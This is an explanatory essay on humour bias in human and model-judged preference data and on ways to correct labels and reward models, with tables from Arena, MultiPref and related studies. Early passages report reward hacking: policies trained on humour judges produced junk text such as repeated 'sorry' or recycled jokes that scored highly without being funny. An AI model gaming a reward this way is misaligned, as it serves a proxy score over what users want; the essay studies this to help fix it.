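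Those captions scored well because the judge had mostly learned how captions usually look and had learned little about why they are funny. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only to someone who sees the hunters as skin parasites. The judge, which had no access to the picture, gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray." It also gave lower scores to captions that contained an @ sign, which was usually part of the author's name. Removing the sign and the text after it raised the score by 0.38 on average.

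Lange added junk captions with a humour score of zero to the judge's training data. The new judge recognised those examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and a caption repeating "sorry" still scored higher than natural captions. A judge that is right 65% of the time about captions written by people can still misjudge nearly everything a policy finds by searching for high scores.

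A general-purpose language model did no better as a judge in an informal experiment posted online. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and the experimenters used GRPO to train Qwen on the scores. When GPT-4.1 judged only how funny each joke was, Qwen repeated well-known jokes. When the experimenters also rewarded originality, Qwen turned to absurd stories with extra jokes at the end. GPT-4.1's scores kept rising, but the experimenters did not find the winning jokes very funny. They collected no ratings from other people, so this is weaker evidence than Lange's survey, but it also suggests that a joke can get a high humour score without being funny.

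Using a learned judge to select jokes may work better than training on its scores. For the joke-writing competition SemEval-2026, Tikhonov and Ivanov had language models write a varied set of candidates, then selected among them with their model of human preferences. In human voting, their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They did not measure how much the selection contributed, and the candidates may already have been good. But unlike Lange's training, selection can only return text that the language models have already written. If all the candidates are readable jokes, even a poor judge cannot return repetitive text such as 44 repetitions of "sorry".

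## Correcting the labels

Developers can reduce humour bias before they train a reward model, either by collecting labels differently or by correcting existing labels. Most published tests of these methods concern other features, such as length, jargon and refusals.

### Asking about humour separately

If raters answer separate questions about humour and quality, they can rate the witty reply as funnier and the plain one as better. Similarly, students who later watched the Dr Fox video enjoyed it without believing that they had learned from it.

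*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset with separate scores for humour. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to the dataset, which contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. In one task, volunteers scored single messages on five-point scales that included quality, creativity and humour. In another, they ranked two or more replies to the same message. The researchers trained their reward models on the rankings and kept the humour scores for later analysis.

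OpenAssistant Conversations published humour and quality scores along with the rankings of replies, so anyone can check how often the funnier of two equally good replies ranks higher. The paper's main text doesn't report a correlation between humour and either quality or rank. Any such figure would reflect the preferences of a fairly narrow group, since 89% of contributors surveyed were men and their median age was 26. A small number of very active volunteers also supplied much of the data.

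Rating humour and quality on separate scales does not prevent a halo effect. A volunteer who has just laughed at a message may also score its quality higher, so it is safer to have different people rate humour and quality. OpenAssistant's design only partly guards against this, because it separates scoring from ranking but has the same volunteer score both a message's humour and its quality.

Humour scores can also be unreliable. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), a competition on judging how funny edited news headlines are, found that judges disagreed far more about some headlines than others. Ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 for a version of one headline with the word "puppies" and 0.4 for a version with "pennies". The "puppies" version would need about five times as many judges for an equally precise average, making its label more expensive. Many headlines that mentioned both Trump and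 hair received high humour scores, so a model trained on the scores could learn to treat those words themselves as signs of humour.

Once raters have answered separately about quality and humour, developers can train the reward model only on which reply is better. They can also add a bonus for humour that depends on the prompt, with a large bonus for a limerick and none for an explanation of a biopsy result. Or they can use the humour answers to estimate how much jokes affect the quality ratings, and subtract that effect.

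### Instructions, fact checks and expert raters

According to Lambert, developers often don't think to give raters criteria that cover biases such as flattery. The same is probably true of humour. A rule about humour might tell raters to give credit for wit if the user asks for it or writes playfully, and otherwise to consider it only when choosing between replies that work equally well. Under this rule, the plain tablecloth reply wins because it explains blotting.

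Developers can revise such a rule while the data arrive. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks partly reserved for calibration. A developer could check how raters applied the rule to pairs in the first delivery that differ in humour, then reword it. If 2% to 5% of pairs differ in humour, as in MultiPref and Arena, a delivery of 5,000 would contain 100 to 250 such pairs.

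The rule helps only if raters notice the missing step. Lambert also mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of a text influences the choice too much. The witty reply begins with its joke, so the rater reads the joke before they can notice the omission. Developers could therefore ask raters to check both replies for errors and omissions before choosing. The check has to include omissions because every sentence of the witty reply may be true. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just searched for errors gave overall scores that tracked errors more closely.

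At the hourly pay of about £13 in Hosking and colleagues' study, a careful check that takes five minutes would cost £1.08 per pair instead of £0.30, so the budget for 10,000 quick labels would buy about 2,800 careful ones. If humour differs in 5% of pairs, the developer would have 140 such pairs instead of 500, and the standard error of the estimated humour bias would rise from about 0.10 to 0.18. That is worthwhile if checking removes most of a bias of 0.8, but not if the bias was only 0.1. Checking also doesn't correct the labels of raters who know that a reply is incomplete and choose it for the joke anyway.

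Expert raters might notice omissions without a separate check. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every pair. Findeis and colleagues calculated each trait's strength separately for each set of labels, using the same measure they used for humour.

| The text has more | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
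| Structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

Length differed in 96% of the pairs, so these figures mean experts chose the longer text about 66% of the time and non-experts about 69%. Using experts would have reduced the preference for length by about a sixth. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer reply can contain more useful information. Replacing raters with GPT-4 Turbo would have strengthened all three preferences. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts, and the AI judge on even simpler ones.

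The comparison lists only the five traits on which the groups differed most, and the smallest of those gaps is 0.06. Humour could not have been among them, because only 2% of the pairs differed in humour, which limits its strength to between about −0.02 and 0.02 for every group. Even if experts always rejected the funnier text and non-experts always chose it, the gap would be only about 0.04. The annotations are public, so a researcher could compare the groups on the roughly 200 pairs that differ in humour, though chance alone could move each group's rate of choosing the funnier text by about 6 percentage points.

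Experts may also overlook an omission that matters to the user. Someone who has cleaned many tablecloths knows to blot the wine first, and may forget that the user needs to be told.

### Pairs in which jokes and quality vary independently

Developers also choose which texts raters compare, and Movva and colleagues found that how those texts are generated largely determines which preferences a dataset can measure. Participants in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from one model, which was asked for four replies with "diverse values", and differ mostly in content. Developers can check for such differences before paying for labels.

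To study jokes, a developer could have a model write four replies to the tablecloth question, one with the joke, one with the advice to blot, one with both and one with neither. Suppose, for simplicity, that the joke adds nothing to quality, that the advice adds 0.5, and that raters have a humour bias of 0.8. Their choices would then fit these scores.

| | No joke | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| Explains blotting | 0.5 | 1.3 |
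| Leaves out blotting | 0 | 0.8 |

If raters compare only the complete plain reply with the incomplete witty one, 57% of them choose the witty one. This shows that the joke is worth 0.3 more to them than the advice, but not how much either is worth. The joke could be worth 0.8 and the advice 0.5, or the joke 0.3 and the advice nothing, and more votes on the same pair cannot show which is true.

Two replies in the same row differ only in the joke, and raters choose the one with the joke 69% of the time, a log-odds of 0.8. Two replies in the same column differ only in the advice, and raters choose the complete one 62% of the time, a log-odds of 0.5.

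Ordinary preference data contain some of all these comparisons, but humour and quality may be correlated. If the correlation is ρ, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many pairs to estimate either effect as precisely as with uncorrelated data. The factor is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. Varying humour independently of quality also stops the reward model from using humour as a proxy for aspects of quality it can't detect.

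Comparing the four replies can also show whether the joke distracts raters. In the table, the advice is worth 0.5 with or without the joke. If raters instead chose the complete reply 62% of the time when neither reply had a joke but only 54% of the time when both did, the joke would be making the omission harder to notice or less important to them.

A balanced design measures the raters' taste but doesn't change it. A reward model trained on these votes would still learn to give the joke 0.8, so the developer would have to change the labels or the score. The jokes may also be unrealistic, because a model told to add a joke to cleaning instructions may write one it would never write unprompted. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the texts come from the model in training or a close relative, so the policy should write the four replies. Somebody should also check that people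 find the jokes funny.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

A developer who already has a dataset can add artificial pairs to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on reward models whose scores favoured jargon and vague language much more than people's judgments did. They took pairs from the training data in which neither text had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected text to include it. They then added a new pair in which the original chosen text was labelled as better than the rewritten one. To limit side effects, they mixed the new pairs with ordinary ones from Arena, and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

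The table shows how the share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with most people changed, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the text with the exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

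The extra training made the models' judgements of flattery and lists worse because the models hadn't favoured either too much before. They had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattering texts less often, so the new pairs pushed them away from the human preference. The same could happen with humour, because a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, whose raters tended to reject flippant jokes, may already score jokes lower than most users would. A developer should therefore compare the reward model's choices with people's before adding pairs that penalise jokes.

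Suppose raters preferred the plain tablecloth reply to one that only recommends a stain remover. Following this method, the developer would add a joke to the stain-remover reply and keep the plain reply as the winner. The label is easy to defend, since the losing reply was already worse. But the joke would appear only in losing replies, and the reward model could learn that jokes always lose. To prevent this, the developer could add the same joke to the winning reply in an equal number of pairs. The pairs would then show the reward model that the joke does not change which reply is better.

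The data also need pairs in which the humorous answer should be preferred. Lambert describes a way to make similar pairs without raters. A model answers a request with and without an added condition, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, and the answer written to meet the condition is labelled as the chosen one. A developer could use "explain this in a funny way" as the condition. These labels would teach the reward model to favour attempts at humour when the user requests it, but not which attempts are funny.

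### Flipping labels

Movva and colleagues instead corrected labels people had already given. Arena voters disliked refusals so much that they often chose an unsafe reply over a correct refusal. The researchers found the pairs with the clearest contrast between an unsafe reply and a refusal, and swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 of them. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

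The model trained on the original labels was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2%. Its accuracy on other skills, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. A modest number of corrections therefore greatly improved its accuracy on safety, although it still got more than half the safety questions wrong.

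The researchers also used the corrected labels to recalculate Arena's ranking of language models. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Arena's Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Biased votes can therefore distort comparisons between existing models as well as the training of new ones.

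Flipping labels is harder for jokes than for unsafe replies. An unsafe reply should always lose to a correct refusal, so every label that favours it can be flipped, but a witty reply should sometimes win. In the tablecloth example, biased raters choose the witty reply 57% of the time, and unbiased raters would choose it 38% of the time. The right correction is to flip 19 of every 57 votes for the witty reply, or one in three. Flipping all of them would teach the reward model that the witty reply should never win. With real data, nobody knows how often unbiased raters would choose the witty reply, so the right fraction to flip is also unknown.

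In the sample of 10,000 Arena pairs, about 500 differed in humour, and the funnier text won about 345 of those. Suppose that 200 of the 500 prompts invited humour and that the funnier text won 170 of those comparisons and 175 of the other 300, or 58%. A developer who looked only at the total would flip 95 votes to produce an even split. If the developer picked them at random from the funnier texts' wins, about 47 would fall on prompts that invited humour, where most of the votes were probably right. If the developer left those prompts alone, 25 flips would produce an even split on the other 300. Even that number assumes that the funnier and plainer texts were equally good on average.

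It would be better to decide pair by pair. The developer could remove the joke from the winning reply and ask new raters to compare the two replies. If the same reply still wins, the joke didn't decide the vote and the label can stay. If it clearly loses, the developer flips the label. If the vote is nearly tied, the label should also stay, because a joke can fairly decide between two replies that work equally well. Five new votes on each of the 300 pairs would cost £450 at the rate Hosking and colleagues paid, which is a small expense once the developer has found the pairs.

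Pairs that contain jokes are also hard to find. The method that Movva and colleagues used to locate refusals found no joke feature in Arena's data, so a developer would need an LLM judge to look for jokes. Since Gemini and Claude often label humour differently, a cautious developer would start with pairs that both label as containing a joke.

Someone must also decide which prompts invite humour. A language model can probably sort the easy ones, such as requests for limericks and questions about chest pain. It is harder to classify a prompt in which the user jokes that the tablecloth has had a glass too many. Several people could judge each of these harder prompts, and if they disagree, the developer could keep the original label. This would leave some biased labels uncorrected but would avoid overruling raters on prompts where reasonable people differ.

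### Removing pairs

A developer who does not want to reverse anybody's vote can delete the doubtful pairs instead. Deleting a vote changes the margin half as much as flipping it. If the funnier text leads 175 to 125, a developer can even the count by flipping 25 of its votes or deleting 50.

Deleting every pair that differs in humour would remove only about 5% of the Arena data, but the reward model could still learn to favour jokes from the informal language that goes with them. Any pairs the judge missed would also remain, and even a few can bias a reward model, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiment. Deletion would also remove the pairs that show when a joke is welcome, and the reward model might then score a dull limerick as highly as a funny one. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it filtered creature words out of its training data, but losing humour would be a greater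 loss to a model than losing most mentions of goblins.

Filtering can also help show why raters chose as they did. Movva and colleagues noticed that Arena voters tended to reject texts that avoided sexual descriptions. To test whether voters simply disliked refusals, they removed every pair in which either text explicitly refused, which was 8.8% of the data. The preference did not change, so refusals alone could not explain it. The same test would work for jokes. If Arena voters still chose the funnier text about 69% of the time with refusals removed, they would be more likely to be responding to humour itself.

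### Whose judgement the new labels express

One objection to all these repairs is that they replace the raters' judgement with the developer's. RLHF is meant for tasks without a written rule for success, but a developer who flips votes for jokes is applying such a rule, and it may be a bad one. Developers may have an unusual sense of humour, or care more than their users do about looking serious.

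Developers' judgement is in the labels from the start, because they choose the prompts and raters and write the instructions. Lambert says buyers also expect to discard a larger share of the early deliveries because of poor quality. Flipping a label is more direct than any of these, but it's also easier to inspect, since a developer can publish the rule and the list of changed labels.

That does not show that the developer's rule is right. A better answer to the objection is to let raters correct their own labels, by telling them about the missing step and asking them to choose again. If they switch to the plain reply, the new label is as much their judgement as the old one, and is better informed. If they keep the witty reply, the objection holds for that pair and the label should stay.

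Movva and colleagues did not ask Arena's voters to reconsider their votes against refusals, and some would probably have chosen the unsafe reply again. Overruling those voters is easier to justify because an unsafe reply can hurt people who had no vote. A joke about a tablecloth seldom harms anyone but the tablecloth's owner, so a developer has much less reason to overrule raters who know what the reply leaves out and still prefer it.

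## Correcting the reward model

A developer can also leave the votes unchanged and separate the taste for jokes from quality inside the reward model. The model still learns that raters like jokes, but the developer excludes that preference from the score.

### Estimating the taste for jokes and leaving it out

Covariate control adds humour to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate term:

logit P(A chosen) = s(A) − s(B) + γ(h(A) − h(B)).

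The logit is the log-odds that raters choose A. The score s(A) stands for A's quality, and h(A) is a humour score from people or an LLM judge. Each extra unit of humour in A raises the log-odds by γ. The developer fits s and γ jointly to the labels, then drops γh and uses s alone as the reward.

In the tablecloth example, 57% of raters choose the witty reply, which gives log-odds of 0.3. The witty reply has a humour score of 1 and the plain one has a score of 0. If γ is 0.8, s(witty) − s(plain) must be 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The correction therefore puts the plain reply ahead by 0.5, its real lead in quality, without changing any labels.

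Arena's leaderboard has used this method since August 2024, though not for humour. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran Arena at the time, describes the correction, called style control. There, s is one number for each language model on the leaderboard, and the extra terms cover length and three kinds of formatting. For length, the feature is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

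which LMSYS then normalised so that the coefficients could be compared. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) count for much more between texts of 20 and 40 tokens than between texts of 500 and 520. The same formula would work badly for a count of jokes. One joke against none gives 1, and so does five jokes against none.

The fit gave these coefficients.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
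|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An increase of one unit in the length feature raises a text's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 56%. Lists seem to matter when the fit leaves out length, but their coefficient falls by about 70% when length is included, because texts with lists also tend to be long. A coefficient for humour would also depend on which other features were included. Some of the preference for funnier texts on Arena may be a dislike of refusals, so a developer should at least control for refusals, length and casual language. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal and features extracted by a language model as possible additions.

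Style control changed the ranks of several models.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first after the correction. The corrected ranks depend on which features LMSYS counted as style, so they aren't necessarily right. Claude 3 Opus gains eight places if style means formatting, but only two if it means length.

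### Controlling for tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash was instructed to ignore what the user had written and sort each model's responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table gives the coefficients from fits with and without the earlier features.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Without |
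|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Voters rewarded cheerfulness but were indifferent to emojis once the fit included tone. When the fit controlled for tone, emojis, length and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Since the emoji coefficient is almost zero, Maverick's fall must come from the other controls.

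None of the five tones corresponds to humour. The instructions to Gemini put sarcasm under "very negative", alongside anger and dismissiveness, while a friendly joke would probably count as positive or very positive. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects that these wins come from users who make requests such as "Roast me" and favour the model that complies. If so, the near-zero coefficient for very negative responses may combine a liking for requested insults with a dislike of unrequested rudeness. The classifier could not separate the two because it had to ignore the user's request.

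Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site's Bradley–Terry ratings include additional features to control for style, and *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code is public, so anyone with humour annotations could add a term for humour and recalculate the ranking. LMArena also planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but it doesn't appear in the entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from August 2025 to October 2026.

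The same log records that in August 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula after noticing that style affected votes differently there. A coefficient for humour estimated from one kind of conversation may therefore be wrong for another. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had found in votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the text on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. A correction for humour will be less reliable, because humour is harder to record exactly than position or company.

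### When the estimate is wrong

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A response that works through a problem step by step is longer and often better, so the length coefficient can include some of the effect of real quality.

Suppose a developer estimates γ with a simple regression like Arena's, and witty replies in the data also tend to be better in ways that the regression doesn't measure. If those merits are worth 0.3, the estimate of γ will be 1.1 instead of 0.8. The developer then subtracts 1.1 from the score of every reply with a joke, although the reward model's real bonus for a joke is 0.8. The witty tablecloth reply ends up 0.8 behind the plain one, although it is only 0.5 worse. Every other reply with a joke also scores 0.3 too low, even if its instructions are complete. If training then uses a KL penalty with β at 0.2, the share of replies with a harmless joke falls from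 10% to about 2%.

A poor humour detector causes the opposite error. If half the variation in its scores is noise, the estimate of γ falls to about 0.4, and subtracting it removes only half the bias. Gemini and Claude differ so much in which texts they label humorous that at least one must be a poor predictor of what raters find funny. Pairs of responses that differ only in a joke would give a better estimate of γ.

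Reward models have a further problem that Arena's ranking does not. Arena gives each language model a single s that stays the same whether or not the model jokes, so a difference in votes between its funny and plain responses can only affect γ. A reward model reads the whole text, so its s can include the joke's 0.8 bonus while γ stays at zero. For any number c, replacing s with s + c·h and γ with γ − c leaves every prediction unchanged. The labels alone therefore cannot determine how much of the bonus belongs to each term, and leaving out γh may remove none of it.

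One solution is to estimate γ separately and hold it fixed while the reward model learns s. Another is to penalise the reward model whenever s goes up and down with humour.

### A separate output for the unwanted feature

Zhang and colleagues used such a penalty for bold type and lists, adapting a design from *ODIN* (2024), which was built for length. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, which give each text a quality score s and a pattern score f. The usual loss applies to their sum:

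ranking loss = −log σ(s(chosen) + f(chosen) − s(rejected) − f(rejected)).

A second loss steers the formatting preference into f:

constraint loss = |ρ(s, n)| − ρ(f, n).

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in each text, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of texts, from −1 to 1. The loss is smallest if s has no correlation with the count and f has a perfect one. The researchers multiplied it by a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to the ranking loss. After training, the developer throws f away. (The paper names f as the output that it keeps, but by its own definitions that must be a slip.)

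Rare features make the correlation unstable. Fewer than 2% of the texts in the training data had bold type, and many batches contained none. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the constraint where no text had it. They tested the results on pairs that differed only in formatting, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted text about half the time. They also tested them on RewardBench, after removing pairs that formatting might decide. All figures are percentages.

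| Training | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads for bold | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads for bold, grouped | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads for both, grouped | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Deleting pairs with either | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

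Grouping nearly eliminated the downside of the correction. Deleting the affected pairs also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else.

Humour is rare enough to need the same grouping. If 5% of pairs differ in humour, a batch of 128 pairs, the size used in this experiment, contains about six such pairs. Jokes are also harder to count than bold words, so an LLM judge would have to supply n, and s could still include the bonus for any jokes the judge missed.

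The constraint also removes every correlation between s and the count, even if raters had a good reason for it. This does little harm for bold type, but for humour it would stop funny limericks from scoring higher than dull ones on average, unless the model scored jokes lower elsewhere. A developer could avoid this by applying the constraint only to prompts that don't invite humour.

### Adjusting the scores after training

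Reward calibration corrects the scores of a finished reward model, so it requires no retraining. To calibrate for humour, a developer could have the model score several hundred practical replies with and without a joke. If the joke adds 0.9 to the score on average and people consider it worth 0.1, the developer subtracts 0.8 from the score of every reply that contains one.

Subtracting the average humour bonus from every joke can leave large errors for particular kinds of joke. Suppose slangy one-liners get a bonus of 1.3 and dry jokes 0.3, and both are equally common. Subtracting the average, 0.8, leaves slangy one-liners scored 0.5 too high and dry jokes 0.5 too low. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write slangy one-liners, even though the average joke no longer has a bonus.

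Calibration also depends on the humour detector every time the reward model scores a text. A joke that the detector misses keeps its full bonus, so training a language model on these scores would favour such jokes. The two-head method uses the detector only when training the reward model, but its quality score can also keep a bonus for jokes the detector missed.

Some corrections add training pairs instead of using detectors. A developer can add jokes to existing texts or borrow replies from other prompts. For the prompt about tablecloths, the plain reply might be paired with a witty reply about repairing a bicycle and labelled as better. Every reply is preferred on its own prompt and rejected on others, so jokes and lists occur equally often among the preferred and rejected replies in these borrowed pairs.

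This trains the reward model to distinguish texts that address the prompt from texts that don't, which should help if it has been rewarding wit regardless of the question. It probably helps less with the two tablecloth replies, because both are relevant. Once the model scores relevant texts 5 points higher than irrelevant ones, each added pair contributes only 0.007 to the loss, and the original votes still determine how much a joke raises the score.

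### Giving humour its own weight

Removing humour from the score altogether would be a mistake for limericks, roasts and users who enjoy jokes. A developer can instead decide how much humour should count for each prompt:

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + w(x) · h(y).

Here w(x) is the weight of humour for prompt x. In the earlier hypothetical split of 500 Arena pairs, the funnier text won 85% of comparisons on the 200 prompts that invited humour and 58% on the 300 practical prompts. In log-odds, the preference for the funnier text is 1.7 on prompts that invited humour, 0.3 on practical prompts, and 0.8 overall. Subtracting 0.8 everywhere would penalise jokes on practical prompts by almost 0.5 and remove about half the credit for jokes on prompts that invited them. With separate weights, the developer could subtract 0.3 on practical prompts and nothing on the others.

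Adding a humour input to a reward model corrects a bias only if the developer also chooses the input's weight. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity between prompt and response. On HH-RLHF, this improved how well the models distinguished chosen and rejected texts, raising their scores from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The extra inputs stay in the final score because the aim is to predict the labels better. A humour input used in this way on HH-RLHF would reproduce the raters' dislike of flippant jokes more accurately, whether or not that dislike was justified.

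*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) includes humour among the 19 attributes it uses to predict which of two Reddit comments a community will vote higher. The others range from sarcasm and politeness to values such as tradition. For each attribute, a large language model rewrote comments to show more or less of it while keeping the meaning, and a small model learned from these rewrites to detect the attribute. The main model combines the detectors' outputs, with weights that depend on the post and the comment. During training, the researchers withheld these outputs more and more often so that the finished model could work without the detectors.

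Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted 84.9% of votes correctly, and a standard reward model 80.9%. Most of that gain came from information about when people had posted, since a version with this information but no attributes reached 83.7%. The attributes helped far more on r/humor, a community for jokes, where adding the nine that describe style, including humour, raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. The experiment did not test humour on its own, so sarcasm or directness may have contributed.

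Some mistakes suggest that the model still relied on surface markers. Under a post about Leonardo DiCaprio and Pokémon, it ranked a comment made up mostly of "haha" above a question that readers had voted higher. Its predictions also became outdated quickly. A model trained on votes from 2022 was correct about 69.3% of the time on votes from January 2023.

PrefPalette estimates what a community likes, and a community's votes can themselves contain humour bias. A developer could use PrefPalette's weights to see where jokes are popular, but would still have to decide where jokes are useful.

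Attribute-conditioned training lets developers make that decision when the model writes. Developers label each training text with scores for several attributes, and the language model learns to write texts that match requested scores. Oprea and Bâra cite SteerLM as a method that breaks quality into controllable dimensions in this way. OpenAssistant's separate scores for quality and humour are in the form this training needs. A developer could then request high quality and no humour for medical questions, and high scores on both for a wedding toast.

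This could work even if jokes had inflated the quality scores. Suppose raters add 0.8 to the quality score of a funny text. A funny text with a score of 4 would then have scored 3.2 without the bonus, while a score of 4 for a text without humour includes no bonus. Requesting a 4 without humour would therefore produce better instructions than requesting a 4 with it.

### Different weights for different users

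Even for the same prompt, one weight won't suit every rater. Movva and colleagues replaced the shared weight for paragraphs over lists in their formula with a separate one for each rater. They assumed that these personal weights follow a normal distribution around the dataset average. The standard deviation was 0.42 for paragraphs over lists and no more than 0.22 for any other feature, so formatting divided raters the most. Estimating personal weights from up to 16 conversations per rater improved predictions by about 0.01 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When only a few conversations were used, choosing ones with a clear contrast in formatting worked better than choosing them at random.

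Suppose users' weights on humour vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one user picks the joke in 12 of 16 pairs that differ only in humour. Those choices alone imply a weight of 1.1. Taking other users into account lowers the best estimate to about 0.36, because 16 choices are weak evidence for such an unusual taste. If only one pair in 20 differs in humour, collecting 16 of them at random would take about 320 comparisons, so a developer would have to select them deliberately or ask the user.

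Movva and colleagues recommend personalising only low-risk features, such as formatting, and leaving out political views, since a model that adapts to those could trap users in an echo chamber. Humour is low-risk in most conversations, but a user who likes jokes about stains may not want one about a biopsy. The weight on humour should therefore depend on the prompt as well as the user. Personal weights also don't correct oversights. Someone who keeps choosing witty replies without noticing that they omit steps will get a model that omits more steps.

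### What each method requires in advance

The methods differ in whether a developer has to suspect humour beforehand and be able to detect it.

| Method | Must name humour? | Needs a humour detector? | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate control | Yes | During training | A reliable estimate of γ |
| Two heads | Yes | During training | Enough humorous texts in a batch |
| Reward calibration | Yes | Whenever it scores a text | The joke's legitimate value |
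| Pairs with added jokes | Yes | No | A model that can write jokes |
| Replies from other prompts | No | No | Prompts on different subjects |
| Attribute-conditioned training | Yes | Scores for the training texts | A humour setting for each prompt |
| Personal weights | Yes | For the user's past choices | Choices or settings from each user |

Corrections need to target the right feature because removing some biases can make others worse. Zhang and colleagues compared an open reward model before and after other researchers retrained it on data designed to reduce several biases. Formatting was not explicitly among them. The model's preference for bold type fell from 95.5% of test pairs to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.
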